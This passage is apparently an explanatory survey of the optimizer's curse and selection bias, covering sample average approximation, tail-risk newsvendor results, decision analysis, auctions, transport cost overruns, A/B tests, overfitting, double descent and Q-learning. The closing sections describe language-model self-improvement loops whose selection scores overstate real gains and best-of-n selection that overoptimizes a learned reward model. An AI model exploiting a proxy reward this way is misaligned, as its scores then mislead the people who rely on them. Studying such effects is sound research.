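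These results concern only *some* minimisers, so they leave open whether a sensible tie-break would find a good decision when several tie for the lowest sample cost. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that tie-breaking cannot always help. They constructed a problem in which the number of samples is proportional to the dimension and another method can learn, but the sample minimiser is probably unique and still overfits. They extended the result to decisions that only approximately minimise the sample cost, and also showed that gradient descent can overfit if it runs for too many steps or takes steps that are too large.

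These are worst-case constructions, so they don't show that a typical high-dimensional problem behaves this way. But they do rule out a general guarantee that SAA will choose good decisions whenever the problem is convex and the sample is somewhat larger than 1/ε².

### Tail risk across many samples

The results so far concern a method's average cost. A retailer that applies the same ordering rule to thousands of products may care more about the worst outcomes, which can come from an unlucky sample as well as from unlucky demand. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, measure this risk with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases. They calculate it from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen the sample, so both the sample and demand vary across cases.

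In the simplest example, one action always costs 1. The other costs 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Someone who judges actions by the average cost of their worst half of outcomes is indifferent between them, because that average is 1 for both. Suppose a rule chooses the first action if the first past observation was a 2, and the second action otherwise. Over all samples and outcomes, the cost is 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half averages 1.25, so the rule is 0.25 worse than either action alone, although every action it chooses is optimal.

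Besbes and Rieger call this extra amount the sample-risk premium. It is zero for anyone who cares only about average cost. The premium is a difference between two true risks, so they distinguish it from the optimizer's curse, which concerns an estimate that is too favourable.

SAA can fail under this criterion however much data it has. Besbes and Rieger (2026) proved this for the newsvendor in *Beyond Expected Profit*. Suppose a seller earns 9 on each unit sold, loses 1 on each unit left over, and judges an order by its average profit in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Demand is zero with probability 4.5 per cent and one unit otherwise. Ordering nothing always earns zero. If the seller orders one unit, the worst 5 per cent consists of 4.5 per cent of cases that lose 1 and 0.5 per cent that earn 9, which also averages zero, so the two orders are equally good.

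SAA orders the unit only if fewer than about 4.5 per cent of the records show zero demand, which happens roughly half the time regardless of the number of records. Across all samples, the seller loses 1 in 2.25 per cent of cases, and in the rest of the worst 5 per cent the seller ordered nothing. The average loss in the worst 5 per cent is therefore 0.45, and it stays near 0.45 as the sample grows. Always ordering the unit or always ordering nothing would make it zero.

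Suppose demand is between zero and one unit, and its distribution can change with the sample size. SAA's worst-case regret is then 5.80 with 100 records and 1.74 with 10,000. Ignoring the data and always ordering one unit has a worst-case regret of 1.

Besbes and Rieger's remedy is to order the mean of all the demand records whose ranks are within n^(3/4) of the rank SAA would use. Suppose there are 10,000 records, demand is equally likely to be zero or the maximum, and SAA uses the record ranked 5,000th. The number of zeros typically varies by about 50 from sample to sample, which is enough to switch SAA between ordering nothing and ordering the maximum. The averaging rule uses the records ranked from 4,000th to 6,000th, so 50 more zeros lower the order by only about 2.5 per cent of the maximum.

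The window must be wider than √n, the scale on which the count of zeros varies, but a wider window also includes records further from the right rank. If its half-width is w, the errors from these two sources are at most of order √n/w and w/n, which balance at w = n^(3/4). The worst-case regret then shrinks as n^(−1/4), and Besbes and Rieger proved that no rule based on the data can achieve a faster rate. For average cost, the best rate is n^(−1/2). Halving the worst-case regret therefore takes 16 times as much data under the tail criterion, compared with four times as much for average cost.

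The permanent failure occurs only when several orders are equally good. When demand is continuous and one order is clearly best, SAA's regret under this criterion goes to zero. Even then, the premium can make up most of the regret. With uniform demand, Besbes and Rieger calculate that its share is 76 per cent at 110 records and 95 per cent at 1,630.

Seeking stability can also worsen results. The rule whose weights minimise worst-case regret under this criterion did worse than SAA on uniform and exponential demand at nearly every sample size plotted. The case for replacing SAA on these grounds is good for a firm that uses one rule many times and fears its worst results, but weak for a seller who mainly wants a low average cost.

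### When each fault dominates

When the objective is average cost, SAA's average optimism includes its average excess cost, so its forecast is off by at least that much on average. The share of the optimism that is excess cost depends mainly on how far apart the options' true costs are compared with the noise in their estimates. The table shows this for two options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 4.

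| Difference in true cost | Chance of choosing the worse option | Average excess cost | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.43 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.96 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.004 | 0.004 |

When the options are nearly equal, SAA often picks the wrong one, but that option is only slightly worse, and almost all the optimism is forecast error. The average loss from choosing wrongly peaks when the options differ by about one standard error, because a difference that size matters but sampling error can still hide it. As the difference grows further, both the loss and the optimism soon become negligible.

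In a smooth problem with one clear optimum and many more records than dimensions, excess cost makes up about half the average optimism. Lam's theorem applies here, so correcting the forecast is likely to help more than changing the decision.

The decision becomes the main worry when there are many dimensions, few records and too little curvature to keep the choice stable. High dimension alone does not make the decision bad. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2017) gives guarantees for sample minimisers in certain supervised learning problems with enough curvature, and the required sample size does not depend on the dimension. Some models with more parameters than records even fit their data perfectly and still predict well, which machine learning researchers call benign overfitting.

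## What is the optimizer's curse in decision analysis?

Decision analysts help organisations choose among distinct options, such as possible factories. They usually estimate values instead of costs, so they pick the option with the highest estimate, which may be too high. They call the estimate minus the option's true value the disappointment, which is the same quantity as optimism.

Brown noticed the effect in 1974, in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates for Capital Investment Projects*. Thaler (1988) explains in *The Winner's Curse* that if a firm considers many projects and selects only a few, those few tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects considered. Rasmusen (1992) says this happens because firms don't adopt projects with low measured values.

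Harrison and March (1984) called the effect "postdecision surprise" and showed that it occurs when a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler's example is a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. Smith and Winkler cite both papers in *The optimizer's curse*.

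### The theorem and its corrected example

Let μₖ be the true value of option k and Vₖ its estimate. Each estimate is unbiased for any given set of true values, μ:

E[Vₖ | μ] = μₖ

Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. The theorem is that

E[Vᵢ − μᵢ] ≥ 0

and that the inequality is strict if another option might have a higher estimate than j.

The chosen option i has the highest estimate and the best option j has the highest true value, so Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ and μᵢ ≤ μⱼ. Hence Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is best.

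This is the same argument that showed SAA's forecast is too low, but it does not require a sample. The estimates can come from an engineer's judgement, their errors can be correlated, and some can be much noisier than others.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment is 0.85, and it would be the same if the three options shared any other true value.

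They then spaced the true values equally. Most of the disappointment figures they printed for this case were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. The table gives spacing and disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Spacing of true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure printed in 2006 |
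|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With options one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54. Of this, 0.32 is value lost by sometimes picking a worse option. The other 0.22 is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best option.

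Smith and Winkler blame an error in their simulation model. The printed figures match the second of those two amounts to within 0.01 at every spacing. So the simulation probably compared the highest estimate with the value of the best option, when it should have used the value of the option chosen. That would leave out the value lost when the chosen option isn't the best one.

### Why the law of iterated expectations does not prevent it

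In July 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the curse in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. One reader had been confused "for a long while" because the result seemed to violate the law of iterated expectations, also known as the tower property. This law says that if you average a quantity's expected value over everything you might learn, you get its overall expected value. So if every estimate is the expected value given the evidence, picking the highest one shouldn't make the forecast wrong on average.

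The law holds, but an unbiased estimate is not generally an expected value given the evidence. An estimate V is unbiased if its average for a given true value μ, E[V | μ], equals μ. The analyst has the estimate and needs the average true value given that estimate, E[μ | V].

For example, suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and its estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The estimate is unbiased in both cases. An estimate of 15 can only come from an option worth 10, and an estimate of −5 can only come from an option worth 0. If an analyst chooses the option with the higher estimate from two independent options like this, that estimate averages 8.75 but the chosen option is worth 6.875 on average, so the expected disappointment is 1.875.

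Now suppose the analyst replaces each estimate with the option's expected value given that estimate, so 15 becomes 10, 5 stays the same, and −5 becomes 0. The options keep the same ranking, so the chosen one is still worth 6.875 on average, but the average forecast is now 6.875 too.

The same holds for any number of options if each Vₖ equals E[μₖ | data]. The data determine which option has the highest estimate, so once they are known, the choice is fixed and its expected value equals its estimate. Averaging over all possible data gives an expected disappointment of zero. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is meant to produce such estimates.

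Gelman's reader gave a slightly different answer, that the chosen option is itself random because the analyst estimates the payoffs by sampling. This is true, but the choice is just as random when the estimates are correct conditional expectations, and in that case there is no curse.

Gelman's example is a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and someone then chooses between two options. Averaging over many situations doesn't remove the bias, because the bias is in the same direction in each one. If the two options are always equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one, the tree's estimated value will be 0.56 too high on average, however many situations it includes.

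### The winner's curse in auctions

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the winner's curse in 1971 in sealed-bid auctions for drilling rights. Thaler explains it for a common-value auction, in which a tract is worth the same to every company but each company has its own estimate of that value. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the tract's value even if the estimates are unbiased overall.

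The highest of three such estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, as with Smith and Winkler's three equal options. An analyst comparing three options can see all three estimates, but a bidder can see only one. Because the rivals' estimates determine whether the bidder wins, a winning bidder must infer that they were probably lower.

The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse also differ in their consequences. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse, in which the winner may lose money or may merely earn less than expected. The optimizer's curse resembles the milder version. An analyst's estimate can be far too high even when the chosen option is the best available, but a bidder's overestimate also raises the price it pays.

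Subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change an analyst's choice, but a bidder who does this alone will lose auctions to rivals who don't. With more rivals, a bidder has to bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that the bidder's estimate was too high, which is a reason to bid lower. Thaler suggests that a company that understands the winner's curse may do best to explain it to its competitors, so that everyone bids less. The three engineers gave competitors that explanation by publishing their paper.

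Fully rational bidders would allow for all this and avoid the curse, but real ones often don't. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, small groups generally made profits, but groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, when the best strategy would have earned them $4.68.

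The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico lost an average of $192,128 in present value. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and other changes in assumptions, and found that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

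### The satisficer's curse

Chosen options can disappoint even when they do not compete with one another. A firm might consider projects one at a time and accept any whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. The resulting disappointment is called the satisficer's curse, because a satisficer takes anything good enough instead of searching for the best. The term is also the title of a 2013 working paper.

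Suppose the projects' true values and the errors in their estimates are both normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. If the firm accepts every project with an estimate above 0, the accepted projects have an average estimate of 1.13 and an average true value of 0.56. If it raises the threshold to 2, these averages become 2.64 and 1.32. The higher threshold more than doubles the average disappointment, but it also more than doubles the average true value of an accepted project.

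Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) argue in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that, as a general result, accepted projects disappoint whenever forecasts influence selection. They add that a higher bar for acceptance increases the disappointment, but that selection still improves the average project.

The first two claims need stronger assumptions than the paper makes. It assumes only that the forecasts are correct on average over all projects. Forecasts that are correct conditional expectations meet that condition, yet the projects chosen using them do not fall short of their forecasts on average. The first claim does hold if each forecast is unbiased given the project's true value.

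Even then, a higher bar can reduce the disappointment by screening out worthless projects. If half the projects are worth 0 and half are worth 100, with the same errors as before, raising the bar from 0 to 3 cuts the average disappointment from 0.27 to less than 0.01.

### Cost overruns on roads and railways

Eliasson and Fosgerau were responding to papers by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who found that transport projects tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast. Flyvbjerg argued that honest errors would scatter more evenly around zero, so the bias must come from deliberate misrepresentation by promoters. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that researchers see outcomes only for projects that were built, and that those projects were chosen partly because their forecasts looked good.

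To see how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors to create forecasts. They then selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, costs and benefits were each about 15 per cent worse than forecast on average. When the standard deviation was 50 per cent, they were about 30 per cent worse. Stricter selection increased the bias. With a list ten times as long, a tenth of it selected and a standard deviation of 40 per cent, costs overran by almost 40 per cent.

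Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50 per cent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the size seen in practice. The simulation can't show that selection caused those overruns, because Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors. They may also have underestimated the bias for errors of a given size, because the bias is larger when projects are more alike, and errors in the official figures probably make the projects look more different than they are.

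Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some promoters deceive, and write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. They also reject his view that such large errors make cost-benefit analysis a misleading guide to choosing projects. In their simulations, the selected projects had a much higher average ratio of true benefits to true costs than the full list, even when the forecasts were very noisy.

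### Launched features in online experiments

Online companies can test for the curse more directly, because they can measure the same effect twice. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't have it. Companies often launch only the features whose measured benefit is statistically significant. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied how adding up the measured effects of those features exaggerates their total impact.

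Suppose a company launches a feature only if its measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. A feature with a true effect of 2 standard errors passes about half the time, and when it does, its measured effect averages 2.77 standard errors, which is 39 per cent too high. When a feature with a true effect of 4 standard errors passes, its measured effect is only about 1 per cent too high on average.

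Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, looked for this exaggeration in 1,026 real experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's data in two and selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half. They didn't use the second half for selection, so it gave an unbiased measure of the same effects.

The effects were generally closer to zero in the second half than in the first. The gap was wider in experiments with smaller samples, and very large effects needed little correction. The exaggeration would probably be smaller in the full experiments, because they are less noisy than the halves. The comparison is useful because it doesn't assume anything about how true effects are distributed.

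*Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler, 2024) estimates that the combined effect of features that met the launch criteria in Amazon's 2023 tests was nearly 60 per cent smaller than the sum of their measured effects. The estimate comes from a Bayesian model rather than a second measurement, and it assumes that true effects are normally distributed. In Kessler's simulations, the model's estimates could be too high or too low when its assumptions were wrong, but they were usually much closer to the truth than the simple sum.

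The correction also varied widely among Amazon's 12 product groups. The corrected total was about 58 per cent of the measured total for one group and only 20 per cent for another. A company that funds its groups according to their measured totals could therefore give some too much money and others too little, even if every feature it launched was worth launching.

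## Where does the same effect appear in machine learning?

Training a predictive model usually means empirical risk minimisation, which is the same method as SAA. The decision is the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network. The samples are labelled examples, and the cost is the size of the model's error on an example. The trained model's sample cost is its training error, and researchers estimate its true cost with the test error, which is the average error on examples not used in training.

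### Least squares with many predictors

Linear regression is one of the few cases in which both errors have exact formulas. Suppose an outcome equals a weighted sum of p predictors plus noise with variance σ². The predictors are normally distributed, and the analyst fits the p weights to n records by least squares. If p is less than n − 1, then on average

training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

test error = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

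The n noise values form a vector in n dimensions, and p weights can cancel the part of it that lies in p of those dimensions. The noise in the other n − p dimensions remains, and its square averages σ² per dimension. Dividing the total, (n − p)σ², by n gives the training formula, σ²(1 − p/n).

To derive the test formula, we can rescale the predictors so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. The average extra squared error on a new example is then the sum of the squared errors in the p weights. With normal predictors, each weight has an average squared error of σ²/(n − p − 1).

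The table gives both errors for 100 records, in multiples of σ². The best possible error is 1 in every row.

| Predictors | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99 |

With 50 predictors the optimism is 1.52σ², whereas the large-sample formula 2pσ²/n gives only 1.00σ². The optimism is also no longer split equally, because the error on new data is 1.02σ² above the best possible error while the training error is only 0.50σ² below it.

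Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, trace the difference to new predictor values. If the new outcomes came at the same predictor values as the records, average optimism would be 2pσ²/n. The other 0.52σ² arises because, by chance, the records vary little in some directions. Least squares estimates the weights badly in those directions, and new examples may vary much more along them. In their simulations with 100 records and 50 predictors, the formula for this extra error was also very accurate for uniformly distributed predictors, but it gave values that were too low for predictors with heavy tails.

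### Overfitting and the train–test gap

Machine learning researchers use "overfitting" for a large gap between training and test error, and also for added flexibility that makes the test error worse. The first is a fault in the forecast of the model's performance, while the second is a fault in the choice of model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) name these separately in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The generalisation gap is the size of the optimism, and the estimation error is how far the chosen model's true error exceeds that of the best model in the class. The best model's own true error is the approximation error. Enlarging the class never raises the approximation error and may lower it, but it usually widens the generalisation gap and raises the estimation error.

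Suppose ten independent predictors each contribute 0.2 to the variance of an outcome, and noise contributes 1. The analyst has 100 records.

| Predictors in the model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| The ten useful ones | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| The ten useful ones and 40 irrelevant ones | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 |

Adding the useful predictors opens a gap between training and test error, but it cuts the test error by almost two thirds, so they are worth keeping. Adding the irrelevant predictors lowers the training error again but nearly doubles the test error, which is overfitting in the strict sense.

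These figures follow from a formula in Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), *Two models of double descent for weak features*, in which omitted predictors act as extra noise. The formula also implies that adding a predictor lowers the average test error only if the predictor removes more than 1/(n − p − 1) of the variance that the model leaves unexplained without it. With 100 records, an eleventh predictor has to remove more than 1.1 per cent of that variance, and a ninety-first more than 11 per cent.

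### Models that fit their training data exactly

Many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples, fit those examples perfectly and still predict well, even though the regression table suggests stopping well before the number of parameters reaches the number of records. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the "double descent" curve to describe this. As a model gains parameters, its test error may fall at first, then climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again.

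Past the peak, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They all have a sample cost of zero, so SAA doesn't distinguish between them, and the training procedure determines which one is chosen. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Near the peak there is almost no choice of solution, and matching the noise often takes huge weights. With more parameters, much smaller weights can match it.

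Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example with 40 records and 100 predictors, in which the signal has variance 1 and the noise 0.04. The model uses a random selection of the predictors. Their formula gives these average test errors:

| Predictors used | Test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

Using all 100 predictors is best here only because the modeller doesn't know which ones matter. If the importance of the predictors falls off as 1/j², where j is a predictor's rank, and the modeller adds them in that order, the test error reaches its minimum of about 0.12 with 14 predictors and is 0.67 with all 100. A well-tuned penalty on large weights also removes the peak, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) showed in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

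An error of 0.67 is still far above the noise level of 0.04. Benign overfitting is the stronger claim that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still come close to the best possible test error. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution does this. There must be many directions that hardly affect predictions, so that the model can fit the noise along them.

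To see why, suppose there are 100 records and a single predictor carries the whole signal. This predictor has variance one and a true weight of one, and the noise also has variance one. The model also contains many minor predictors unrelated to the outcome. The test errors are approximate, and the lowest possible is 1.

| Minor predictors | Variance of each | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.03 |
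| 150 | 0.067 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.84 |

With 10,000 minor predictors of variance 0.001, the fit spreads the noise over so many small weights that their effects nearly cancel on a new example. With only 150, the noise is spread over too few weights for their effects to cancel. If the 10,000 each have variance 0.1, small weights on them can reproduce the signal as well as the noise, so the fit gives the one useful predictor a weight of about 0.09 instead of 1. In this kind of problem, the number of records must be much larger than the total variance of the minor predictors and much smaller than the number of those predictors.

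How the training procedure chooses among weights that fit the training data equally well also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that overfitting can be benign under a family of measures of the size of the weights. But it may not be benign when the procedure minimises the sum of their absolute values. Earlier results showing benign overfitting in that case assumed normally distributed predictors. Barzilai and Shamir found that the excess error can grow with the logarithm of the sample size when each predictor is equally likely to be plus or minus a fixed amount.

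*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory of double descent for deep networks. Double descent also does not mean that a larger model is always better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists noise, signal strength, features, optimiser and regularisation among the factors that shape the curve. In diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes conditions under which overfitting turns from benign to harmful and the second descent disappears.

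Researchers also disagree about how much needs explaining. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that flexible models with a preference for simple solutions behave this way, and that decades-old theory covers them. One of Wilson's tools is a uniform convergence bound with weights. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model h a prior probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − α, no model's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than

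√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/α)) / (2n))

If the prior favours models with short descriptions, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples gets a margin of about 6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A model that has memorised a million random yes-or-no labels needs about a million bits, so its margin is about 59 points, which is more than the 50 per cent error rate of a coin toss.

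Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this general kind. Classical theory has a theorem linking a simple *class* of models to a small generalisation gap, but no such theorem applies when an individual model is called simple because it has small weights or a short description. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it holds for any prior fixed in advance, and it is tight only if training finds a model that fits well and had a high prior probability. Whether real data allow this is an empirical question that the bound doesn't answer.

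### Choosing among trained models

Teams usually train many models and keep the one with the best score on validation data. This is SAA with the trained models as the options. Suppose 20 models are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the team scores them on 500 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best score will average 83.3 per cent. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because models tested on the same examples tend to make many of the same mistakes.

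Choosing a model by its estimated error can lead to a worse model as well as an overoptimistic estimate. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the settings of a classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The tuning minimised an error estimate from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Averaged over the datasets, the estimate fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as further tuning fitted quirks of the sample. The rise was not due to a limitation of the classifier, which had an error rate of 12.50 per cent with plenty of data and the right settings, close to the theoretical minimum of 12.38 per cent.

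Cawley and Talbot conclude that an unbiased estimate is not enough for choosing a model, because random variation can still move its minimum to the wrong setting. They found that the resulting loss in performance was often as large as the difference between competing learning algorithms, so a comparison of algorithms can depend on how carefully researchers tuned each one.

Public benchmarks raise the same worry on a larger scale, because thousands of researchers choose among models using one test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that had been heavily used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures to build new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then scored models from a decade of research on them.

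Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while an older type of model fell from 85.6 to 73.1. If the cause were overfitting to the test set, more recent models should have lost the most, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original test set corresponded to an extra 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones.

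Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. For any single model, they couldn't separate the effect of harder images from that of reuse, so some overfitting may have occurred. The evidence suggests that reuse wasn't the main cause of the drop, and strongly suggests that a decade of reuse hadn't led researchers to the wrong models.

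### Maximisation bias in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards. The method called Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, which is below one, gives later rewards less weight.

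Q-learning is subject to the optimizer's curse because each update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors of equal size, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The update passes this error back to the action that led to that choice. If each maximum adds an upward bias of b and the noise doesn't shrink, the total bias builds up to γb/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 9b when γ is 0.9.

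Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each piece of experience to update only one of them. To update A, the program picks the next action with the highest estimate in A but takes its value from B. If B's errors are independent of A's, that value is right on average for the action picked, so with the ten worthless actions it averages 0.

The double method removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double method picks the better action 76 per cent of the time, so its estimate averages 0.76. This matches the average value of the action it chooses but is 0.24 below the value of the best action.

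The overestimates often differ between actions, so correcting them can change which action looks best. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested the double method on Atari video games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) and found that it reduced overestimation and led to much better play in several of the games.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a newer form of selection, in which a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model sees its current instructions and four mistakes it made with them, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small set of selection items and keeps the best one if it beats the current version, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

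Hu and Tang's main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question", and reused one set of 16, 64 or 256 selection items in every round. They measured the real accuracy on 600 held-out items. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and ran each version of the loop eight times.

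When the loop used only 16 selection items, its final score was between 13 and 20 points higher than the real accuracy. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. In the 16-item loops on Banking77, scores on the selection items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error.

Selecting instructions with more items improved the forecast in every case, but it led to better instructions only on some tasks. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the extra items made no detectable difference to the real gain.

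Most rewrites did harm. In separate runs that measured every version on held-out items, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first round were improvements. That looks like a good reason to demand stronger evidence before accepting one, so Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

- A significance test required the new version to beat the current one convincingly. With 16 items, it gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on TREC for the smaller and larger models.
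- A confirmation rule chose the best version on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average with 16 items.
- A Bayesian rule allowed for the typical effect of a rewrite, as measured in pilot runs. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above.

The average differences for the confirmation and Bayesian rules could be chance, but none of the three rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Hu and Tang suggest a possible reason, which they call lock-in. The current instructions were accepted partly because of luck on the selection items. A new version is scored on the same items and has to beat that lucky score, so greedy acceptance is already stricter than it looks. The data fit this account, although the experiments didn't isolate the mechanism. With 16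 items, rewrites that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh items.

Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the instructions. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. The new scores removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points is about as large as a typical gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

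The problem persisted with a newer model and better starting instructions. In the four planned runs per task with Qwen3.5-4B, 16-item loops showed apparent gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. The problem also appeared in GEPA, a published program for optimising instructions. With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2.

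With 256 items, GEPA's validation scores were within 3 points of true performance, but its real gains were no larger than with 16. Scoring each candidate on more items leaves less of the budget for finding new ones, and with the same budget the 16-item version did about ten times as much search. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed list of proposals, avoids most of this trade-off. Its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points with the larger set. All these experiments used written instructions and automatically scored tasks, so they do not show what happens when agents rewrite their own code.

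### Best-of-n selection with a learned reward

Many requests to a language model have no reference answer to grade against, so developers train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n responses, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score.

The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then generated n responses to each prompt and selected the one that a smaller model scored highest. As n grew, the smaller model's score for the selected response kept rising, while the large model's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. They fitted the curve d(a − bd) to the large model's score, where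 a and b are constants and d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far selection has shifted the responses. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b).

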